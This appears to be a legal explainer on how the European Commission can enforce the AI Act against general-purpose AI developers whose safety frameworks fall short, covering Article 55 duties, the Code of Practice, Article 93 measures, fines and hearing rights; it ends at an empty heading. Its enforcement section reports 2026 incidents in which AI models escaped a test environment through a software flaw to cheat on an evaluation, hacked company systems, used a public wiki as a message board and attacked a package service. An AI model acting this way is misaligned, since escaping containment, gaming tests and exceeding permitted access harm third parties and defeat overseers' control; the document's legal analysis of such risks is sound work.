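# Procedural Rights and Court Review of EU Findings Against General-Purpose AI Providers

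## What can the EU do to an AI developer whose safety framework it finds inadequate?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and national authorities enforce many of those rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the chapter on companies that develop the large models on which such systems run. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from these companies, test their models, demand changes, restrict a model's availability on the EU market or remove it, and impose fines. By early December 2026 it had used only the mildest of these powers. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

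### Models, systemic risk and safety frameworks

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb, under which a model falls in this class if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language. The company that develops the model and places it on the EU market is its "provider". Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

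Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, or risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, a model can also fall into this class because it significantly affects the EU's internal market for other reasons. Providers must notify the Commission of these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, run model evaluations, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Most of these duties are in Article 55.

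A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Typically, the company names dangerous capabilities, sets levels at which each becomes alarming, and commits to tests and safeguards at each level. Several developers wrote such policies before any law required them to manage these risks. The Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, connects these policies to the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, while others must show this in some other way.

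The Act provides no separate procedure for judging a safety framework. "Inadequacy finding" is only shorthand for a Commission conclusion that a framework does not meet the provider's legal duties. The Commission must reach and act on that conclusion through its general powers over model providers.

### Who acts

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A national regulator therefore cannot open its own case against a provider for breaching that chapter. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also describes the Office as the sole authority for these rules.

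The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and it has no legal personality. A developer challenging the Office's actions therefore brings its case against the Commission.

The AI Office is small for the task. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The advocacy group Pour Demain judged the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to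 systemic risks. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### The powers, from mildest to most severe

The European Commission's online edition of the Act, as amended in July 2026, gives the wording of the four main powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

1. Request for information (Article 91): the Commission may request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under the Act, and any further information necessary for assessing whether the provider complies.
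2. Evaluation (Article 92): the AI Office may examine the model itself, and the Commission may for this purpose request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.
3. Request for measures (Article 93): on conditions that differ from one measure to another, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
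4. Fine (Article 101): the Commission may fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first two powers are for gathering information. An information request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model for compliance after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 92 does not require insufficient answers before this second kind of evaluation.

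Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider can be fined under Article 101 for not complying with a requested measure, just as it can for not answering an information request or refusing access to a model. A restriction can fall well short of a ban. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it could mean certain model versions or functions are unavailable in the EU.

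Many cases may end before the EU demands anything. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission may make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A dispute over a safety framework could therefore end with the developer rewriting the framework and the Commission making the new version binding. This is an inference from Article 93, since the Commission has announced no such commitments so far.

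The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any developer with turnover above €500 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take account of commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. The Procedural Regulation (Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755) sets out the detailed rules for this process.

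The list is only roughly in order of severity. For a company with many European customers, a recall of its main model could easily cost more than 3% of one year's sales. The wording of Article 101 also does not require the Commission to follow the list in order, because an infringement of the Act is a ground for a fine whether or not the Commission has first requested measures.

### The timetable

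Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office relied on cooperation. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before EU regulators, calls its approach in those months very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said in advance that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the enforcement powers began.

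The transitional rules in Article 111, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, give providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The extra time does not apply to the frontier models released in 2026, so it is of little use to a developer whose newest model is in question.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Cornelißen notes that the Act's rules for model providers were not postponed and already apply.

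### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The powers took effect amid a series of incidents. In July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Stan reported that two models had escaped a secure test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, in order to cheat on their evaluation. Days later Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a news item carried by Euronext, an EU official said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

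The first formal step came on Monday 24 August, when, according to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its requests. In an interview published that Wednesday in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some reports give the date as 1 September, probably because of coverage such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which quoted a written statement by Virkkunen that day.

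Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that received information requests. In the Euractiv interview, that figure refers to the questions about copyright. The questions about safety went to some developers of the most advanced models, and Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with several. The Commission did not name the recipients.

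The safety questions covered much of what a safety framework deals with. Virkkunen listed questions about how developers protect their models from theft by humans or AI, what access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor people's use of a model after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their duties under Article 55. The Commission could therefore draw on the answers to find a framework inadequate, though nobody there has announced that aim.

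The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer such a letter, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine only if it does not answer that one either. The text of Article 91 does not set out these two stages.

The Commission took a harder tone in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and on 11 September researchers published details of an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Asked about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's press briefing that day, the spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who quotes the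 remarks from the news agency AFP, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was describing a power the Commission already had under Article 93, and he announced no measure against any company.

In the same week, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after gaining access to both. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and Cornelißen does not present its tests as an evaluation under Article 92.

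In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The AI Office sent these requests after it judged the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026). A Commission spokesperson, cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), said the Commission had asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

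Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research activities. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested the Act's reach on that ground in October. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would need another basis for acting against the two companies, such as shortcomings in how they manage the risks of models already on the market.

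In an open letter, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, to follow up the information requests with every further step, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that, according to the Commission's spokesperson, it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that date there was no public sign of a formal proceeding, a request for measures or a fine against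 any model provider.

### The two EU courts

A developer that wants a Commission decision struck down must first bring its case to the General Court in Luxembourg, which examines both the facts and the law. The losing party may appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. Article 101 gives the power to cancel, reduce or increase a fine to the "Court of Justice of the European Union". In the EU treaties, that name covers the whole institution, including both courts, so a case about a fine also starts in the General Court.

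Whether a developer tested its model thoroughly enough, or whether its safeguards would stop a determined thief, is largely a question of fact. A developer that loses on such a question in the General Court normally cannot reopen it on appeal.

Neither the General Court nor the Court of Justice is known to have ruled on the Commission's powers over model providers. The wording of the articles and the roles of the two courts are settled law. How judges would apply that wording to a document as technical as a safety framework can only be inferred, mostly from judgments on competition, chemicals, pesticides and digital platforms, where companies have contested EU authorities' findings for much longer.

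## On what legal ground can a safety framework be found inadequate?

To find a safety framework inadequate, the Commission has to connect each weakness to a provision of the AI Act. For the most capable models, the main provision is Article 55. Expert opinion that a framework is poor does not give the Commission any power over the developer.

### The four duties in Article 55

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, reproduces the wording. Under Article 55(1), a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

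- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave);
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
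- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of these duties refers to a safety framework, a policy or a threshold. A provider could comply with Article 55 without writing a framework if it assessed and reduced its risks well and recorded how it did so. Even an excellent framework would not ensure compliance if the provider did not carry it out.

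The Commission would thus have to base its criticism on one of the four duties in Article 55. Outdated tests fall under (a), a neglected type of risk under (b), and weak protection against theft of the model under (d). Some criticisms fall under none of them, because Article 55 does not require a provider, for example, to publish its framework or to let outsiders approve a release.

Point (b) is the widest and vaguest duty. Points (a) and (d) at least contain a standard, the "state of the art" in testing and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Point (b) has no standard for how much risk may remain, so the Commission and a developer could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the developer had mitigated the risk enough.

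Point (b) also covers risks from a model's development, which is relevant to the dispute over the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The two provisions would be consistent if the duty began when a provider had a model on the market, and then extended to risks from developing that model further. This reading is an inference, and it would not help the Commission with a model that a company has never released.

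### What the Code requires of a framework

The requirement to have a framework comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, made it the first commitment of the chapter on safety and security. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from their models acceptable. It must describe:

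- the points in a model's life at which the provider runs additional, lighter tests;
- the criteria by which the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, including "systemic risk tiers", and the reasons for them;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far;
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed with a model;
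- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the provider updates the framework.

The tiers are the Code's version of the thresholds in developers' own policies. Each provider sets its own criteria but has to justify them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared the Code with policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to its summary of the Code, signatories must decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable.

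Signatories must implement the framework as well as write it. They must confirm it at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the Office should already have the framework when it assesses whether it is inadequate. The Code also requires signatories themselves to review the framework's adequacy (whether its processes suit the risks of their models) and their own adherence to it. They must do this at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss that points to unacceptable risk.

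### What signing gives a provider

Article 55(2) gives providers the right to rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is available. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standardisation bodies draw up to support EU laws. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the duties the standard covers.

Article 55(2) attaches the presumption of conformity only to standards, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as offering it too. The EU legislature rejected that view in recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The recital states that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and is not itself binding, but this one is consistent with Article 55(2).

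Signing still has advantages. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and signatories can expect less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to safety frameworks, and Meta is not on the list.

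The July amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that applies a law without changing it. But Article 55(2) still requires providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Read literally, this requirement could now apply to every provider, including those that signed a code. The sensible solution is in Recital 41, which says providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

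### Why a breach of the Code is only evidence

A breach of the Code is not in itself an infringement of the Act. Article 55(2) lets providers comply by other adequate means, and Article 101, on fines, refers to infringements of the Act's provisions, not of the Code. This follows fairly clearly from the text, although no court has confirmed it. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance either, as Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the chapter's objectives, so the Commission could find against a provider that had followed every measure.

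A breach can still weigh heavily as evidence. A signatory that drops a measure loses the easiest way of showing compliance and has to explain what it did instead. The Code allows such explanations, since its recitals state that a provider may achieve equal or better safety by other means.

Some lawyers have given the Code more weight. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued from the third draft that the Court of Justice would treat the finished Code as "part of EU law". The Court already treats harmonised standards that way. Ebers expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, after which compliance would bring a presumption of conformity. Companies could in theory choose other methods, but the Code would still shape how the Commission interpreted and enforced their duties.

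The first two steps of this argument no longer hold after the July 2026 amendment, because there is no longer an approving act and the legislature has denied the presumption. The Code still has practical influence. The AI Office may monitor whether providers adhere to it, and the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. A court might also consult the Code to learn what experts regarded as good practice in 2025, but it would need a firmer basis to treat the Code's measures as binding law.

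Ebers also argued that the Code must not add duties to the Act. One of his examples was a draft requirement that providers obtain external risk assessments before release, which he could not find in Article 55. A developer could raise this objection whether or not the Code is law. If the Commission rested a finding on a Code measure with no basis in Article 55, the developer could reply that the legislature had never imposed that duty.

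### Which measures Article 93 allows

Once the Commission has tied a weakness in a safety framework to a duty, it needs a legal power to address that weakness. The natural choice is the power to request measures, but the wording of Article 93(1), which grants it, suits safety frameworks badly. In the Commission's edition of the Act, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, the paragraph has three points, all subject to the condition "where necessary and appropriate". No court has interpreted them, so the readings below are inference.

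**Point (a)** allows the Commission to request measures to comply with "Articles 53 and 54" but does not mention Article 55. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and the summary of training content. Article 54 requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU.

On the narrow reading, the Commission cannot use point (a) to enforce Article 55 because point (a) omits it. Article 91, on information requests, refers to documents under "Articles 53 and 55", so the drafters named Article 55 when they wanted to include it. They also wrote a separate rule for systemic risk in point (b). Because a provider can be fined for ignoring a request, judges would probably hesitate to add an article that the legislature left out.

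On the broad reading, the omission is a drafting error. The Commission is also responsible for enforcing Article 55, and it seems odd that it could demand a copyright policy but not a risk assessment. Drafters do confuse these article numbers, as in Recital 41 of the July amendment, which cites "Article 54(2)" for the right to rely on a code when the rule is in Article 55(2). But the legislature left Article 93 unchanged when it amended the Act that month, which makes it harder to argue that the omission was accidental.

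The Commission could also act indirectly, through the two articles that point (a) does name. Article 53 requires up-to-date documentation of a model's testing and evaluation results. Article 54 requires a foreign provider to enable its EU representative to verify that the provider has met its Article 55 duties. The Commission could therefore demand missing test records, or insist that a foreign provider give its representative what it needs for the check. These demands would improve the documentation and might expose a weak framework, but they would not oblige the provider to strengthen its safeguards.

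**Point (b)** allows the Commission to request "mitigation measures", which comes closest to demanding a stronger framework. It applies only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk ...". On the narrow reading, the AI Office or its appointed experts must have examined the model itself. On a broader reading, the evaluation could consist largely of reviewing documents and internal procedures. Article 92 gives the broader reading some support, because it permits evaluations to assess the provider's compliance. On either reading, the AI Office must have opened an evaluation, so the replies to the information requests of August and October 2026 could not meet the condition on their own.

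The concern must also be about a systemic risk, so a badly drafted document is not enough. Point (b) would not apply if an evaluation showed that the model was harmless, however poor the framework was. A provider that had broken no rule could still fall under point (b) if the evaluation showed serious danger. The meaning of "mitigation measure" is less clear. The term certainly covers safeguards on the model, such as filters or limits on access. It may also cover changes to the way a company manages risk, since Article 93 does not restrict it to technical measures.

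Point (c) allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and adds no condition of its own. On the broad reading, the Commission need only show that the step is necessary and appropriate. It would not need to carry out an evaluation or establish an infringement, so the most severe measure would have the loosest condition. On the narrow reading, point (c) depends on the grounds in (a) or (b), so a restriction is a stronger remedy for the same problems.

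Other provisions support some limit of this kind. For high-risk AI systems, Article 83 provides for withdrawal over formal faults only if the faults persist, and Article 82 allows national authorities to act against a compliant system only after they find that it presents a risk. The Procedural Regulation (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026) requires a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning one that holds at first sight, even for an urgent order to keep a model off the market. It would be strange if an ordinary restriction required less. However, the legislature wrote a condition into point (b) and could have done the same in point (c). A court might take a middle position and accept a restriction where the Commission had shown either a breach of Article 55 or a substantiated risk, but not where it had shown only that a document was poorly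 written.

The readings lead to different results for a framework that looks weak on paper when the AI Office has run no evaluation:

| Power | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article 93(1)(a) | The Commission can demand better documentation, but not better risk assessment or safeguards | It can demand compliance with Article 55 |
| Article 93(1)(b) | It can demand nothing until the AI Office has examined the model | It still needs an evaluation, though one based largely on documents may be enough |
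| Article 93(1)(c) | It cannot restrict the model unless the provider has also breached Article 53 or 54 | It can restrict the model if that is necessary and appropriate |

The narrow readings of points (a) and (b) fit the current text better, so a cautious Commission would open an evaluation before requesting any change to a developer's safeguards.

### Fines reach Article 55 directly

Article 101(1)(a) allows a fine where a provider has "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation". Article 55 is clearly one of those provisions, and the Commission can impose the fine without first evaluating the model.

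On the narrow reading of Article 93, the Commission could fine a provider for breaching Article 55 but could not order it to end the breach. To impose a fine, the Commission must establish both an actual infringement and intent or negligence, whereas point (b) of Article 93 requires only a serious and substantiated concern. Article 101 also does not empower the Commission to order a change to the safety framework. A fined provider would still have good reason to change it, since its duties under Article 55 continue and a later breach could bring another fine.

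### AI systems built on a provider's own model

The July 2026 amendment created a separate enforcement route for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for most such systems since 27 July. Article 75a allows it to investigate, inspect and request information. A company may decline a simple request, but not a binding decision. Under Articles 75b and 75c, the AI Office can make a company's commitments binding, declare that a system does not comply, order the company to correct this, and impose fines and daily penalties. Article 75d protects the company's rights of defence and its access to the file. This power to order compliance is clearer than any in Article 93, but it covers duties that apply to systems, so the AI Office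 probably could not use it to demand a new safety framework for the underlying model. In autumn 2026 the Commission consulted on draft procedural rules for this route, including rules on access to the file and limitation periods (the time limits for imposing and enforcing penalties). The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft in November, but recommended more protection for third parties that supply information and equal treatment on time limits.

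### Example: a framework with no thresholds

Suppose a developer has signed the Code, and its safety framework lists biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers. In the framework, the developer promises suitable precautions but does not define a level of risk at which any particular safeguard becomes necessary.

The developer has departed from the Code, which requires risk tiers and a description of the safeguards for each. That departure alone would not establish an infringement of the Act. To find one, the Commission would probably rely on Article 55(1)(b) and argue that a company that does not know when a risk becomes unacceptable cannot properly assess or mitigate it.

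The developer's best defence is its records. It can plausibly claim to have met the duty by other means if they show that staff tested each model for the named dangers, judged the results and added safeguards before release. If the records contain little beyond the framework, the missing thresholds become evidence that no serious assessment took place.

On the narrow readings, without an evaluation the Commission could demand better documentation or open proceedings for a fine, but it could not order the developer to adopt thresholds. If an evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could request mitigation measures. Even then, a request for safeguards against the danger it had found would be easier to defend legally than one that prescribed how the developer should write its framework.

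### Example: a developer that ignores its own thresholds

A second developer has a detailed framework, which says that if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help, the company will not release it until specified safeguards are in place. Testing shows that a new model can carry out such an attack, but the company releases it without the safeguards.

This developer has broken the Code's commitment to implement its framework. Ignoring a company policy is still not an infringement of the Act, but the case under Article 55(1)(b) is much stronger than in the first example. The developer had judged that a model with this ability needed certain safeguards, and its test results showed that the model had the ability. The same documents would help the Commission prove intent or negligence, which it must do to impose a fine.

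The developer might reply that the threshold had proved too cautious, or that other safeguards worked equally well. Both defences are possible in principle, since the Code allows signatories to update their frameworks and requires them to explain each change in a changelog. An update made and explained before the release would be far more convincing than one made after the Commission's first letter.

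On the narrow reading of point (b), even this developer's own alarming test results would not be enough for a request for measures, because they do not come from an evaluation under Article 92. Only the AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission can carry out such an evaluation. The results would, however, give the Office a strong reason to begin one.

The two cases create an incentive to avoid clear commitments, because a developer that sets no limits leaves less evidence against itself than one that sets clear limits and then ignores them. The Code counters this by requiring signatories to write their limits down. Developers outside the Code must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance under Article 55(2), which would be hard for a company with neither thresholds nor good records.

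## When must the Commission hear the developer, and what must it say?

Before the Commission demands a change to a model or fines its developer, it normally has to explain its objections and let the developer answer them. Article 94 of the AI Act gives the developer the right to be heard before a request for measures, while Article 101(2) and the Procedural Regulation give it that right before a fine. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right in both cases, but the rules on fines are far more detailed.

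### The rule behind Article 94

Article 94 of the AI Act applies Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 to providers of general-purpose models, without affecting more specific procedural rights elsewhere in the Act. Regulation 2019/1020 is the EU's general law on market surveillance, under which national authorities check that products such as toys and machines comply with EU rules. Article 18 protects the companies that make or sell those products.

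In the order in which a company would meet them, its requirements are:

1. Hearing: before the authority acts, it must give the company an opportunity to be heard, within an appropriate period of at least 10 working days. In urgent cases it may act first and hear the company afterwards.
2. Exact grounds: any measure, decision or order must state the exact grounds for it.
3. Notification: the authority must communicate the measure to the company without delay, and at the same time tell it which remedies it has and how long it has to use them.

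The period must be "appropriate", and 10 working days is only the minimum. That may be enough for a developer that has to supply a missing document, but one that faces the withdrawal of its main model could reasonably argue that it needs more time to collect test results and consult outside experts. Article 18 does not prescribe the form of the hearing, so an exchange of letters can be enough.

To give "exact grounds" for ordering a heater off the market, a national authority must identify the defect and the rule the heater breaks, not just state that the heater is unsafe. The manufacturer can then dispute the finding or repair the product.

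### Applying a product-safety rule to the Commission

Article 94 applies these requirements "mutatis mutandis" ("with the necessary changes"). Most of the changes are easy to work out. The Commission takes the place of the national authority, the provider takes the place of the manufacturer or seller, and the AI Act takes the place of the product rules.

The rule on remedies needs a bigger adjustment, because Article 18 refers to remedies under the law of the member state concerned, and national courts cannot annul an act of the Commission. The Commission would therefore have to tell the developer that it can bring an action in the General Court, and the deadline for doing so. This is an inference from the two texts, though it is hard to see how else Article 94 could work.

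It is less clear which of the Commission's steps require a hearing. A request for measures almost certainly does, because the threat of a fine makes it similar in substance to the orders Article 18 covers.

A court would probably not require the Commission to hear a developer before sending it an information request. A developer could argue that the request is also a "measure" that requires a prior hearing, but this argument is weak because the developer can put its case in its answer, and Article 91 has its own list of what such a request must contain. On this reading, the Commission had no duty to hear the companies before it sent its letters of August and October 2026.

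### The procedure before a fine

Article 101(2) gives a provider the right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings (its provisional case) before any decision to fine. These findings resemble the charges in a trial, except that the Commission both writes them and decides the case.

Article 7 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation gives a provider at least 21 days to respond, and the Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives after the deadline. The response must be in writing, and the provider has no right to an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition cases. The recitals justify the written procedure as a way to reconcile efficient proceedings with the right to be heard.

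The annex limits the response to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, for a total of 235,000 characters, or somewhat under 40,000 words of English. That is generous for a dispute about one threshold but tight for one about a developer's entire approach to risk. Supporting documents do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A developer can therefore attach its test reports, but it cannot avoid the limit by moving its arguments into an appendix.

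Some formal rules could make the deadline harder to meet. Providers must send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, and a document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. A developer that submits its response late on the last evening therefore risks missing the deadline, because the Commission might not send the acknowledgement until the next day. Supporting documents in a language that is not an official EU language need a translation, so a Chinese developer might have to translate a large volume of test records within the same 21 days.

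Under Article 13, when the Commission sets a time limit, it must take account of the interests concerned, in particular the possibility of exercising the right to be heard. A provider can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the time limit expires. The extension is not automatic, since the Commission first considers whether the request is well substantiated and whether more time could harm the investigation.

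### The two procedures compared

| | Request for measures (Article 93) | Fine (Article 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right to be heard | Article 94, which applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 | Article 101(2) and the Procedural Regulation |
| What the Commission must send first | No particular document | Preliminary findings |
| Minimum time to respond | 10 working days | 21 days |
| Form of the response | Not specified | Writing only |
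| Length of the response | No limit | 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters, plus evidence |
| Extension | Possible under the wording of Article 13, though its application here is uncertain | Possible under Article 13, on a reasoned request before the deadline |

In practice, the minimum periods differ by about a week. If the Commission wrote to a developer on Monday 1 February 2027, the minimum period would end on 15 February for a request for measures and on 22 February for preliminary findings.

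The uncertainty about extensions comes from the Procedural Regulation. Article 1 limits its subject matter to model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, but Article 13 refers to any time limit that the Commission sets under the AI Act, which includes a deadline for commenting on a proposed restriction. A developer facing such a deadline loses nothing by relying on Article 13, because even if the Commission considered that article inapplicable, it would still have to allow an "appropriate" period under Article 18.

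The lack of preliminary findings matters more than the extra week. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission sends a preliminary finding of a breach before the final decision, which can both impose a fine and order a change in practices (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The AI Act separates fines from requests for changes. The Commission can request a change under Article 93 without first sending preliminary findings, and the Procedural Regulation expressly allows the Commission to use its other powers before it opens proceedings for a fine.

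Article 18 would make little sense if the Commission could ask for comments without revealing its objections. Under settled EU law, a person must be able to comment effectively on the facts and arguments an authority intends to use. The Commission would therefore have to send the developer some account of its case before requesting a measure, even though no provision names that account or sets its format.

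### Structured dialogue does not replace the hearing

The AI Office may choose whether to hold a structured dialogue before it requests measures, so a developer cannot insist on one or challenge a measure merely because none took place. The developer is, however, entitled to the hearing under Article 18.

A dialogue might still count as the hearing if the Office had presented its specific objections and allowed at least 10 working days for a reply. A general conversation about good practice would not be enough. Under the Procedural Regulation, an invitation to talk restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

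### What the industry asked for

The Commission published a draft of the Procedural Regulation in March 2026. According to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings and limited the answer to 50 pages. Fourteen days usually contain 10 working days, so the minimum for a company facing a fine was about the same as the time Article 18 gives a company facing a request for measures, and shorter if a public holiday fell within the 14 days.

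CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, called the period "disproportionately tight" for such complex technology. It asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which it said was in line with EU competition law. It also wanted the Commission to be able to waive the page limit when a company gave good reasons.

The final text extended the time limit from 14 days to 21, half the increase requested. The page limit stayed at 50, and the annex contains no waiver. Article 13 allows but does not require the Commission to give a company extra weeks in a difficult case. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to the outside experts who evaluate their models. The final text allows providers to submit reasoned observations on those experts' independence and expertise.

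The industry's case for more time is fairly strong. Three weeks is short when a safety framework may depend on hundreds of tests by different teams, and a developer may need to run new experiments to answer a criticism of an old one. But the largest developers release new models every few months, so with a longer deadline the Commission could end up arguing about a model that the company has already replaced. The Commission can address both concerns by using its power to extend the deadline when a developer explains which experiment it needs to run and how long that will take.

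### What the Charter adds

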